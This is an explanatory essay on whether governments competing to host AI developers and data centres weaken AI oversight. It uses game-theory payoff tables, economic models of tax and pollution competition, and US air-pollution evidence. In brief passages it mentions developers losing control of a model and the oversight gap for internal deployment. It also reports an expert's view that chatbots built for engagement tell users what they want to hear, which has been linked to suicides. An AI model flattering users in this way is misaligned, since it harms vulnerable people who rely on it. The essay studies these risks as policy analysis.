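# Competition among governments to attract AI industry, and its effect on the oversight of AI

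## What the claim says and how it can be tested

US state governments that want a data centre, a building full of the computers on which companies train and run AI models, often exempt those computers from sales tax. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered a different incentive when he told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026).

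Both offers are moves in a competition among governments to attract AI industry, and many writers argue that this competition weakens the oversight of AI. They argue that because AI companies can choose where to work and governments want them, each government drops or fails to adopt rules it would otherwise have, and the risks those rules would have reduced go unmanaged. Lawyers and economists use the term regulatory competition when governments set rules to attract companies from other jurisdictions or to keep the ones they have. A race to the bottom is regulatory competition that leaves every government with weaker rules than it would choose if none could lose companies to the others.

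The host government is the national, state or local government of the place where an AI company, laboratory or data centre is located. An incentive is a tax exemption, grant, cheap input or other benefit that it offers a company to locate there. Oversight means the rules, inspections, reporting duties and enforcement by which a government checks what AI developers and operators do. A government can forgo much of the tax on a data centre and still inspect it, so a tax exemption alone is not evidence of a race to the bottom. The claim holds only if governments compete on rules as well as money. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, did so in June 2026 when he promised AI companies the world's most attractive "legal and fiscal" framework, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026).

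### What a government can host

A developer's headquarters, with its researchers, is probably the most valuable thing a government can win. It brings highly paid jobs and the income tax on them, tends to attract other companies, and gives ministers influence with the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risks that come with it arise during development, before a product is released. A model under test might damage outside computer systems, or thieves might copy it. In the worst case, the developers lose control of the model, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend and they cannot stop it. Harm of that kind would spread beyond the host country.

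A data centre brings construction work, property tax and a very large customer for the local power company. ABC News notes that it employs relatively few people. Its drawbacks, which are also mostly local, are noise, water use, generator exhaust and sometimes higher electricity bills for the neighbours. A start-up brings little at first except the hope that it will grow, and the risk depends on what it sells.

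A deployed service, such as a chatbot, hardly needs a host country, since people can use it where the developer has no office. It can harm users wherever they live, and people who misuse it, for example to commit fraud or get help making a biological weapon, can cause harm wherever they choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered in rounds and could revise their answers, includes a comment from one who pointed to documented suicides in which AI had played a part. The expert thought competition was a major factor, because a company that wants to keep people talking has reason to build a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. This competition is among companies, and it would exist even if the whole world had one government.

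If competition weakens oversight, one would expect the damage to be worst in rules on the development of frontier AI, and mildest where the people who suffer can vote against the people who made the deal. A host government gains nearly all of the jobs and tax revenue from a laboratory but would bear only a small part of the harm from a worldwide accident. A noisy data centre, by contrast, angers voters in the same territory that receives the tax revenue.

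### What only the host can check

Any government can set market-access rules, which apply to products sold or used on its territory, wherever the developer is located. A developer that moves abroad must still follow these rules to keep its customers there. Location-based rules apply because the developer, its staff or its computers are on the government's territory, so a company can avoid them by moving.

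Some kinds of oversight are hard to carry out from outside the host country. A state can send inspectors into a laboratory or compel its staff to testify only if it has power over the building and the people. The clearest case is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. If the host government does not oversee this use, quite possibly no other government will, because nothing is sold and a foreign government therefore has no customers to protect and no market to close. A foreign government can ask for documents about the model when the developer later wants to sell something there, but by then the internal use has already happened.

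A government that hosts a data centre has less leverage for oversight. It can count the machines and cut off the power, but the people who know what the model does may work on another continent. It can also make disclosure a condition of the tax break. Argentina's proposed incentive scheme, as ABC News describes it, does not require companies to report their energy or water use.

If a government keeps strict location-based rules and a laboratory leaves, it loses both the jobs and the power to inspect. A conscientious government could therefore loosen its rules to keep some oversight, even if it gave no thought to revenue.

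### The history of the phrase

That dilemma is older than AI. In a dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a US Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis (1933) described how American states had once limited the size and powers of companies and then, one after another, removed the limits. According to Brandeis, the big industrial states did so because they had concluded that the limits were futile, not because they had changed their minds about them. A company could simply take out its charter (the legal document that creates it) in a smaller state that wanted the fees. New York, for example, gave General Electric its own charter in 1892, with terms copied from New Jersey's law, because the governor expected the company to incorporate in New Jersey otherwise. Brandeis wrote that "the race was one not of diligence but of laxity," and that the industrial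 states gave way to keep the revenue and control they had when companies incorporated at home.

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that American states had joined in a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders against managers. His target was Delaware, the legal home of many large companies that do most of their business elsewhere. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition among states gives shareholders what they want, a view that became the idea of a "race to the top" (Ahdieh 2012). Winter's argument assumed that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers cheat them. In AI, no group seems able to apply similar pressure, because the people an accident might harm do not set the price of anything the developer needs.

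Writers on pollution and labour standards later adopted the phrase. They feared that, to attract factories, states would allow more pollution, especially where the wind carried the smoke over the border, and countries would tolerate worse working conditions. The analogy with company charters is loose in one respect, because a company can reincorporate by filing paperwork, while a factory has to move physically. This difference matters for AI too, since research staff would also have to move.

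Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) extended the argument to AI in *AI regulation*. In their account, governments compete through their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property, and companies try to capture the rule-makers. Governments and companies must then balance regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, against fragmentation, in which companies face many rules that do not fit together.

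### Competing for investment and competing for power

GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* (2026) observes that public debate uses the phrase "AI race" for everything from tension between the US and China to the local politics of where to build data centres. A government may join such a race because it wants companies to invest on its territory rather than elsewhere, or because it fears that a rival power will lead in AI. Politicians often give both reasons at once. At the United Nations in September 2026, Milei said that Argentina wanted to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI, and that the West must lead the technology so that it accords with Western values, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that merging economic and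 security goals helps US companies, because any call for accountability then looks like a threat to the nation.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the security version the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out the reasoning behind this belief, arguing that Western companies spend engineers and money on compliance while their Chinese competitors carry no comparable burden at home. That last point fits poorly with Abiri's description of Chinese law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments, filings about algorithms and adherence to "core socialist values". Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and Abiri takes this as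 a sign that the race loosens rules in China too, but concedes that scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

Both motives can lead governments to loosen rules, but they predict different conduct. A government that competes for investment worries about any place a company might choose instead, friendly or not. It has most reason to loosen location-based rules, and little reason to loosen anything for a company that cannot move. A government that fears a rival power worries about one country and wants its own developers to be fast. It will loosen any rule that slows them, including rules they could not escape by moving, even if no company threatens to leave. It may also act against companies' interests. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to hold China back, and the AI Now Institute notes that such limits left the chip company Nvidia and the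 cloud company Oracle unhappy. A government that only wanted their investment would probably not have imposed those limits.

The United States offers a rough test. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a federal government that asserts influence over the whole AI industry, mainly to win the race with China, while California and New York have enacted AI laws close to the Biden administration's earlier approach. A company can move to another state more easily than it can leave the country, so competition for investment should affect the states more than the federal government. If that competition were the main influence on AI oversight, the states should have been the ones to avoid regulating. But other factors could easily explain why they weren't. California has so many AI developers that it may not worry about losing investment, and party politics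 divides these states from the federal government anyway.

The remedies for the two motives differ as well. If host governments agree on a common minimum, or a national law binds every state, none of them gains by offering looser rules in the areas it covers. This does not address the fear of a rival outside the agreement. That fear calls for some arrangement with the rival, or proof that looser rules do not produce a lead. Abiri tries to prove this with figures in which the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that such a short lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. A national law can remove the motive to undercut other states while serving the motive to stay ahead of a foreign rival. In 2025, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, which would end the differences among states,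 and gave national security and American innovation as its reasons.

### The causal steps

For competition over investment to leave AI risks unmanaged, roughly five things have to happen.

1. AI companies can move, or can put their next office or data centre somewhere else. It would count against this if companies under stricter rules stayed and kept expanding while comparable places offered lighter ones. Abiri argues that investment in fact flows toward regulated markets.
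2. Governments believe that rules will drive companies away. Companies encourage the belief with exit threats, statements that they will leave, or not invest, if a government adopts a rule. Evidence against this step would be officials who hear such threats, judge them empty and legislate as planned.
3. Governments bid for the companies. If a government offered AI companies only what it offers every business, or would have made the same offer with no other place in the running, there would be no competition to speak of.
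4. The bid includes rules or their enforcement. Bids made up entirely of money, land and electricity would count against this. So would a government that loosened mainly market-access rules, because a company gains no relief from those by moving. Enforcement is easy to overlook here. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) deals with sandboxes, schemes in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and warns that companies may favour whichever national sandbox has a reputation for an easier passage, although the same Act applies in all of them.
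5. The weaker oversight leaves a risk unmanaged. This fails if the lost rule never reduced the risk, or if something else covers it, such as another government's market-access rule, the courts, or precautions that developers keep up for their own reasons.

Some of these steps can be true even if others are false. If governments wrongly believe that companies can move, they will still weaken their rules, and the remedy is better information about companies' real options. Many threats to leave also have little to do with oversight. The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI threatened to relocate if the US government did not give it enough support. In 2025, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to go overseas, but the warning, which Abiri quotes, was about energy supply. A government could provide the support or the energy without changing its AI rules.

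Lobbying is the most obvious rival explanation for the fourth step. A company that doesn't intend to leave can still persuade a legislature to drop a bill, and another expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* blamed races among developers for increasing such lobbying. Governments may also choose light-touch regulation (voluntary guidance, existing law or duties without penalties) because they think it is better policy, or because they lack the staff for anything else.

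Comparing countries does not easily distinguish between these explanations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted comprehensive bills with binding duties, while jurisdictions with more developed AI industries have chosen voluntary approaches. Governments that have an AI industry may regulate it lightly for fear of losing it, but light rules may also have attracted the industry in the first place, or companies already there may have lobbied for them. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the claim, since countries with little AI industry have the most to gain by offering lighter rules than others, yet these four are drafting the strictest laws. The study states that it cannot determine whether ambitious regulation and the presence of industry are linked, and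 the draft bills may never become law.

The claim is also hard to test because most AI rules are new or do not exist yet. A state that relaxed a limit on smoke left a record of the old limit and the new one. Milei's pledge, which AS/COA's *What Argentina Needs to Fulfill its AI Ambitions* describes as a promise not to regulate "preemptively", repeals no existing rule. To show that competition weakened oversight in such a case, one has to show what the government would have enacted without the competition. The best evidence is usually a bill that the government drafted and then withdrew, delayed or cut down.

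## Why competing governments might set rules too low

Judging what a government would have enacted without competition requires an explanation of how competition changes its choice. The usual explanation comes from game theory. An example with two countries and one laboratory is enough to show what that explanation depends on.

### Two countries and one laboratory

Countries A and B both want to host a company's AI laboratory. Hosting it is worth 10 to either country, counting jobs, tax revenue and influence. Each government chooses strict or light rules without knowing what the other will choose. The company prefers light rules, so it goes to the country with the lighter rules, or is equally likely to choose either country if their rules are the same. Under light rules, the laboratory causes an expected harm of 8 (perhaps from a small chance of a very large accident), split equally between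 the two countries. Under strict rules, it causes no harm.

If both governments are strict, each has an even chance of gaining 10 and suffers no harm, so its expected result is 5. If both are light, each has the same chance but bears 4 of the harm wherever the laboratory ends up, so its expected result is 1. If only A is light, A is certain to get the laboratory and ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. B gets no laboratory but bears the other half of the harm, and ends up with −4. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

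| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| **A light** | 6, −4 | 1, 1 |

A does better with light rules whether B is strict (6 against 5) or light (1 against −4), so light rules are what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B's government reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when both could have had 5 with strict rules. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, describes the alleged race to the bottom in pollution rules as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has to be careless or corrupt for this to happen, and each has counted the harm to its own people correctly. Neither gains an advantage, because with equally light rules each still has an even chance of getting the laboratory.

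A government has a much stronger motive to loosen its rules when it expects its neighbour to do so than when it merely hopes to attract a laboratory from a strict neighbour. If B is strict, A gains only 1 by loosening. If B has already loosened, A gains 5, because the laboratory will work under light rules anyway, and by staying strict A would bear half the harm and get none of the jobs.

Now suppose that the company ignores the rules when it chooses a location and considers only things like researchers and electricity. Each country has an even chance of getting the laboratory whatever its rules, and harm arises only if the laboratory lands in a country with light rules. If both countries have strict rules, each still gets 5, and if both have light rules, each still gets 1. If only A has light rules, each country expects 5 from hosting, but there is an even chance that the laboratory lands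 in A and causes harm of 8. The expected harm is therefore 4, and each country bears 2 of it, which leaves each with 3.

| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **A light** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Loosening its rules now lowers A's payoff by 2 whatever B does, so strict rules are the dominant strategy. The governments no longer face a dilemma, even though half the harm still crosses the border. The outcome depends on whether rules affect where the company goes, or whether governments believe they do.

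Whether the harm crosses the border also matters. Suppose the company does follow the lighter rules, but the whole harm of 8 falls on the host. If only A has light rules, it gets 10 − 8 = 2, less than the 5 it gets when both countries are strict, so it has no reason to undercut a strict neighbour. If B already has light rules, A gets 1 by matching them and 0 by staying strict, so it matches them. Both countries may then stay strict or both may stay light, depending on what each expects the other to do. Two governments that trusted each other could keep strict rules without any penalty for cheating. When half the harm falls abroad, trust is not enough, because A would undercut B even if it were certain that B would stay strict.

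### When competition does no damage

The example leaves out taxes and subsidies, which governments can also use to compete. Economists who included them found that competition can be harmless or even useful.

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that towns compete for residents. Households move to the town whose mix of taxes and services suits them, so a town that charges too much for too little loses people. Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition* surveys modern versions of this model, in which each town charges every resident a flat "head tax" equal to the cost of serving that person. The result is efficient, meaning that no central authority could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Later economists extended the idea to companies, which pay for the roads and policing they use. In these models, competition discourages government waste, but only under demanding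 conditions. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba, 2007) notes that Tiebout set out seven of them, and Wilson considers it obvious that real governments do not have such well-fitted taxes.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, worked out what happens when a government has to tax something that can leave. They imagined many identical jurisdictions that share a fixed national stock of capital (buildings, machines and the like), which moves freely to wherever it earns most. Each government pays for public services, P, with a tax T on each of the K units of capital in its territory and a head tax H that it cannot raise above a given level:

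P = TK + H

Each government wants the best mix of services and private consumption, C, for its residents. It assumes that the other governments will not react to what it does, and that it is too small to affect the national return on capital. When the limit on the head tax binds, its best choice satisfies

U_P / U_C = 1 / (1 − Tφ/K), where φ = −dK/dT

The left side is the amount of private consumption a resident would give up for one more unit of services. Since a unit of services takes one unit of consumption to produce, the ideal value is 1. The term φ is the capital the government expects to lose when it raises the tax by one unit. If it expects to lose any, the right side is greater than 1, so the government stops adding services while residents would still pay for more.

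Wilson puts the same condition more simply as MB = MC − tΔK. The benefit of the last unit of services must cover its cost plus the tax revenue lost when capital leaves (ΔK is negative). Suppose, for example, that the tax makes up 20 per cent of the total cost of using capital, and that a 1 per cent rise in this cost drives away 1 per cent of the capital. The government will then fund only services worth at least 1.25 for every 1 it spends.

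The model assumes a fixed total stock of capital, so if all governments raise the tax at once, no capital moves and its owners simply earn less. A government that raises the tax alone loses capital to its neighbours and isn't compensated for their gain. The fixed stock is a strong assumption in the case of AI. Strict rules everywhere might reduce the total amount that companies invest, and governments would then be right to expect some loss even if they acted together.

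The model is about services and taxes. Two years later Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, added pollution rules. In their model each community chooses a tax on capital and a limit on emissions. More capital makes workers more productive and so raises wages, while a tighter limit drives some capital away. If the residents are alike and decide by majority vote, the community sets the tax on capital at zero and tightens the limit until

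MRS = f_e

*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) uses MRS for the consumption a resident would give up to avoid one more unit of pollution, and f_e for the output that unit makes possible. A planner who cared about the whole country would choose the same pollution limit as the competing governments, so they compete without a race to the bottom.

The result depends on the tax on capital being zero. With no net revenue from capital, a community that relaxes its pollution limit gains only the extra wages, and its own residents breathe the extra smoke. If the tax is above zero, each new factory also brings in revenue, so the community relaxes the limit further than it should. Revesz concludes that subsidies have the opposite effect, because a community that pays companies to come loses money on each one and so has a reason to make its pollution rules stricter than they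 should be.

Oates lists the other conditions for competition to be efficient: each government must be small in the capital market, must not act strategically towards its neighbours, and must have whatever taxes it needs, and pollution must stay within the borders of the place that produces it. When any of these fails, the result can be inefficient, though not always by much. In a simulation that Oates cites, competition over taxes on capital cost governments less than 3 per cent of revenue in most cases, provided they served their residents well. Oates warns that this figure does not carry over directly to competition over rules.

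### Paying in money or in rules

In these models, a government with enough money can compete without weakening its rules. In the laboratory example, if light rules would save the company 5 in costs and delay, a strict government can match a light one by paying the company 5. If the whole harm of 8 would fall at home, paying leaves the government with 10 − 5 = 5, while loosening the rules leaves it with 10 − 8 = 2, so it should pay. Its rival may pay too, and the bidding may go on until the winner keeps very little, but what the winner gives up goes to the company, and nobody is hurt in an accident.

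A government that can't afford subsidies can offer companies only weaker rules or nothing. When governments compete for the same companies, we would therefore expect those short of cash to offer weaker rules and those with plenty to offer subsidies.

Even a poor government can offer a tax exemption, because the exemption requires no cash in advance and only gives up revenue the government might never have had. Once the tax is zero, though, any further financial incentive has to be a subsidy. Weaker rules should therefore appear mainly where a government has no money for a subsidy and has either already waived the tax or cannot do without the revenue. Argentina's offer of both low taxes and no AI regulation fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because a government that simply dislikes regulation could make the same offer.

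The other refinement matters more for frontier AI. If half of the harm from light rules falls abroad, the host suffers only 4 of the total 8, which is less than the 5 it would have to pay in cash. Even a rich government then prefers to loosen its rules. Having money to offer instead gives a government reason to keep a rule only when enough of the harm would fall on the host itself. If this explanation is right, a wealthy government will pay to attract data centres and still limit their noise and exhaust, but it may be quite willing to relax a rule against a worldwide accident. Evidence that wealthy governments loosen their local rules as readily as poor ones would count against this explanation.

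Governments may also be unable to compensate developers for some of the losses that stricter rules cause. A developer in a close contest, for example, could value a few months' head start at more than most governments could pay.

### The dispute over federal minimum standards

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz used the Oates and Schwab model to argue against a standard justification for US environmental law, which is that states would weaken their rules to compete with one another if there were no federal minimum standards. Revesz (1997) restates the argument and answers its critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*.

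Revesz compares states to sellers that offer companies the right to locate there, with taxes and rules as the price. He argues that competition among sellers is normally good, so those who think it harmful here ought to explain why. The Oates and Schwab model shows that competition among states can work well. Revesz accepts that real states may behave strategically and end up with bad rules. These could be too lax if a company has market power over the state, but they could as easily be too strict if the state has market power over the company. Excessive standards would call for a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

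Revesz also doubts that a federal minimum would stop a race if there were one. One state might have weak pollution rules and strict worker safety rules, while its neighbour has the reverse, and industry is content to stay in both. If Congress then imposes strict pollution rules on everyone, the state that had weak ones becomes more expensive and starts to lose companies, so it loosens its worker safety rules to keep them. If Congress sets worker safety rules as well, the competition moves to consumer law, and finally to taxes. Wilson describes a similar problem with enforcement. In one model, two countries that compete for cross-border shoppers agree on tax rates and then audit shops less often, which partly undoes the agreement. An agreement on AI rules could fail in the same way if governments did not also agree on the number of inspectors.

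Revesz still considers pollution that crosses state lines a compelling reason for federal action when the states cannot bargain over it. He treats this problem as separate from the race to the bottom, and either can occur without the other, since smoke can drift over a border even if factories cannot move, and states can undercut each other's rules even if the smoke stays local. The distinction matters for AI because, if the worst accidents would harm people everywhere, that harm is a reason for a common rule for frontier developers whether or not governments compete to attract them. Evidence that companies rarely move would not remove that reason.

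Two of the critics whom Revesz answers, the law professors Daniel Esty and Kirsten Engel, focused on how states behave in practice. Esty argued that states are not like small sellers who must take the market price, because a state that cuts its standards slightly may gain more than it loses from the resulting damage. Revesz replied that a seller can gain by undercutting the others only if the going price is too high, which here would mean that the existing standards were too strict. That reply assumes many small competitors, so it is weaker when a few governments are bidding for one large project. Revesz acknowledges a model by James Brander in which two states compete for a single firm with market power and set rules that are too weak.

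Esty also thought it useful to drive competition out of environmental policy even if it moved elsewhere, because environmental damage is hard to value and sometimes irreversible, while the costs of other policies are easier to compare. Revesz answered that uncertainty can make a dilemma less severe as well as more severe, and that irreversible damage is a reason for caution by whichever government is in charge. On AI, Esty's argument seems stronger. A subsidy appears in a budget, where voters and opponents can object to it, but the consequences of not carrying out an inspection stay hidden until something goes wrong.

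Engel surveyed officials and others who influence state environmental standards and reported that a substantial minority of states relaxed those standards to attract industry. Engel also drew on studies in which such standards had little effect on where companies located. If both findings are right, the states accepted more pollution and attracted almost no industry in return. Revesz objected that a small effect may still be worth having, and that relaxing a standard does no harm if the old one was too strict. Engel's survey could not settle the second point because it did not measure how good the original standards were.

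### How well AI fits

Some of the assumptions under which competition is harmless clearly fail for frontier AI. Oates sorts pollution by how far it reaches. Oates favours a central standard for greenhouse gases, because conditions in any one place depend on everyone's combined emissions, which a local government can barely change on its own. Local standards do better for drinking water, because its quality depends only on what happens locally. Oates finds no general answer for pollutants that harm both the place they come from and its neighbours. An uncontrolled frontier model would be close to the greenhouse case, while the noise of a data centre is close to the drinking water case, so one theory of competition for "AI industry" can hardly cover both.

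The assumption that there are many small companies also fails. Only a few developers train frontier models, and a single laboratory or large data centre can matter to a whole region's economy. Governments know who their rivals are and respond to their offers. This is closer to Brander's model of two states and one firm than to Oates and Schwab's model of many communities. But governments can have market power as well as companies, as Revesz says. A place with something scarce, such as a large pool of researchers or hundreds of millions of customers, can keep strict rules that other places could not.

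Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, asks whether AI meets the conditions under which regulatory competition produces good rules. States must be free to set their own rules, which they are. Everyone must be able to see how well different rules work, which in practice takes a team of specialised lawyers. Governments must be able to change their rules quickly, but Smuha notes that the European Union needs the cooperation of 27 member states to do so. Companies must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, which Smuha thinks is unlikely. Finally, one state's rules must do little harm to other states. This condition is not met when, for instance, a country makes AI systems purely for export or for use against foreigners, as in cyberattacks and election meddling.

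Smuha doubts that the conditions for beneficial competition are met, but this does not imply that a race to the bottom is likely. High moving costs weaken both the discipline that competition imposes on governments and the temptation to undercut each other. If companies cannot leave, governments learn nothing from departures, but they also have no need to relax their rules. The cost of moving for AI companies therefore matters to both sides of the argument.

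Smuha also describes a pressure towards stricter rules. When a large market adopts requirements for AI systems, foreign companies that sell there must meet them, but their competitors that sell only at home need not. The exporters then lobby their own government to impose the same requirements on everyone, and the rules spread. Smuha, writing when the European Commission had announced an AI law but not yet proposed it, thought that the fear of a race to the bottom had not fully come true and that governments were slowly converging on some basic principles. As Smuha says, this pressure depends on a large market that is open to foreign sellers. It also arises only when companies sell a product, so it does not push governments to oversee internal deployment.

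Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold are less hopeful that strict rules will spread. In their model of a single country, the government decides whether to regulate, companies decide whether to comply or evade, and the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or pursue it, if necessary abroad. Finally, a company can withdraw its product from the market. The two-country example leaves out this threat, which a company can make without moving any employees. Governments that tolerate evasion let companies exploit differences between countries' rules. If each government insists that its own rules apply, the rules become fragmented, and companies may have to build separate versions of an AI model for different countries or withhold it from some. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to insist on their own rules in the areas they consider most important, such as computing infrastructure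 and training data, and to cooperate mainly within blocs of allies.

They also give capture a large role. In their view, technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Capture and competition are hard to distinguish in a case like that, since a small country that hosts many companies' European headquarters has reasons to please them even if nobody lobbies.

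Weak enforcement can also arise without a rival government. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators in a game where each group copies whatever behaviour has the highest payoff. Enforcement costs a regulator money, and punishing an offender costs more. Since the regulator receives the same funding whether or not it does the work, it always does better by cutting corners, however severe the punishment for developers. Enforcement survives only when regulators are rewarded for catching unsafe developers, or when users can refuse products overseen by a regulator with a bad reputation. Lax enforcement in a country that hosts AI companies therefore does not show that the country was competing for them.

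### Rivalry for power, and the price of strict rules

The two-country example needs a change to cover a government that loosens rules because it fears a rival power, since nobody expects American and Chinese developers to choose between the two countries according to their rules. Suppose instead that each country has its own laboratory, which stays where it is, and that the 10 is the value of having the leading one. Light rules make a laboratory faster, but each laboratory under light rules causes harm of 8, split equally between the countries. If both countries are strict, each has an even chance of the 10, which is worth 5. If only one is light, its laboratory leads, so it gets 6 and the other gets −4. If both are light, each still has an even chance of the 10 but bears 8 of harm, so both end up at −3. Light rules are still the dominant strategy, and the outcome is worse than when the two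 countries competed for a single laboratory.

This is roughly the reasoning behind the Regulation Sacrifice, which Abiri says depends on three premises: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

The result depends on how much a lead is worth and whether rules slow developers. If rivals catch up within months, being ahead is worth less than 10, perhaps 6. A country then gets 3 when both are strict and only 2 if it alone loosens. If its rival has light rules, it gets −4 by staying strict and −5 by loosening as well. Strict rules are then better whatever the rival does, and in this example that is true whenever the lead is worth less than 8. If rules do not slow developers at all, strict rules are better however valuable the lead is, because loosening adds harm and no speed. If either argument is right, a country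 has a reason to keep its safeguards without waiting for an agreement with its rival.

Neither premise is certain. A lead of a few months may matter little for ordinary products but a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development, since a small advantage could then grow. Abiri says that much of the research on how rules affect competitiveness concerns environmental regulation, and cites a review that found generally small effects. Requiring a factory to install a filter may affect competitiveness differently from requiring a laboratory to delay a model. On the third premise, Abiri argues that less oversight would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then to biological weapons made with the help of AI, and finally to systems that nobody can control. Those harms would cross borders, so a country that loosened its rules would add to the danger it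 hoped to escape.

The opposing argument is that heavy rules also do damage. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". ITIF reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in online platforms, or the work of 355 engineers for a year. It also reports that US companies have paid 83 per cent of all fines under the EU's data protection law, although they account for 10 per cent of the EU's imports of information and communications services, and that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of uncertainty over the Digital Markets Act.

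Most of these costs, though real, do not come from AI oversight as this debate understands it. The two laws deal with competition and privacy, and both work as market-access rules. Companies also pay fines for breaking rules, so the totals are a poor guide to the cost of obeying them. To support its claim that foreign regulation helps China, ITIF cites a RAND study in which the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3 to 13 per cent in two months. But the rise followed the release of DeepSeek's cheaper R1 model, and the largest gains were in developing countries.

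Still, the general objection, which Revesz made to Engel, is sound. Whether competition does harm depends on how good the rules were before it began. In the example with one laboratory, strict rules do not reduce the laboratory's value to its host. Suppose instead that they do. Two countries with strict rules are still better off than two with light rules unless the strict rules remove more than 8 of the laboratory's original value of 10. Beyond that point, the lost value exceeds the harm the rules prevent, and governments that undercut each other would be correcting a mistake. ITIF counts hours and fines but does not estimate the harm that the rules prevent, so its figures cannot show that any AI rule has passed that point.

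## What earlier competitions over pollution, labour and company law show

The models show when competition could push rules too low, but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers have studied older fields, where companies and rules have existed long enough to produce data. In *Antitrust Regulation*, the economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux recalls a 2008 conference where Congressman Barney Frank described how effectively companies fought proposed rules by claiming that the costs would force them to move. She asked whether Congress had any way to assess those threats, and Frank replied that legislators needed scholars' help with that kind of question.

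*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour, the environment, company law and finance. It sets two conditions for a regulatory race. Companies must move across borders because regulation differs, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. The review concludes that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, politics inside each jurisdiction keeps rules different. Where rules do converge, governments have usually harmonised them deliberately or copied one another.

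The studies behind that verdict disagree with each other more than it suggests, and some newer ones point the other way.

### Whether polluting factories moved

Some of the best evidence that rules affect where companies produce comes from US air pollution law. In the 1970s the federal government set national limits for pollutants such as carbon monoxide and ozone. In areas where the air exceeded a limit, plants that emitted that pollutant faced stricter rules than the same kind of plant elsewhere. For instance, they had to install state-of-the-art equipment when they made large investments, and after 1977 they had to offset any new emissions with cuts nearby.

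Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants from five censuses between 1967 and 1987. Because the stricter rules applied only to emitters, Greenstone could compare polluting and non-polluting plants in the same county and years. A local recession would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison. The model also accounted for each plant's usual growth and for nationwide changes in its industry.

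Between 1972 and 1987, counties over the pollution limits lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 118,000 to 1,065,000. That was 3.4 per cent of all manufacturing employment. The estimates for lost capital and output were too imprecise to rule out zero loss.

Many of those jobs may not have moved elsewhere. Greenstone could not tell whether the lost production moved to a cleaner county, moved abroad or ended. Plants that stayed open also grew more slowly, so relocation explains only part of the loss. The figure could also overstate the loss by as much as a factor of two, because a company that moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one widens the gap between the two counties by 200.

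Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, questioned how Greenstone had classified the counties. Before 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency judged whole regions, but Greenstone had inferred each county's status from that county's pollution monitors. Using the official designations, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on employment in dirty industries before 1978, but a loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988. That loss is close to Greenstone's total, but over fewer years.

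By then, the rules for new plants had become tougher, and the number of counties under strict rules for airborne particles had fallen from 2,069, about two-thirds of the country, to 433. Companies had more reason to avoid the strict counties and many more places to go instead. Cropper and colleagues do not separate the two effects. If the number of alternative locations matters, a common rule that covers most places would remove much of the reason to move, even if some places stayed outside it.

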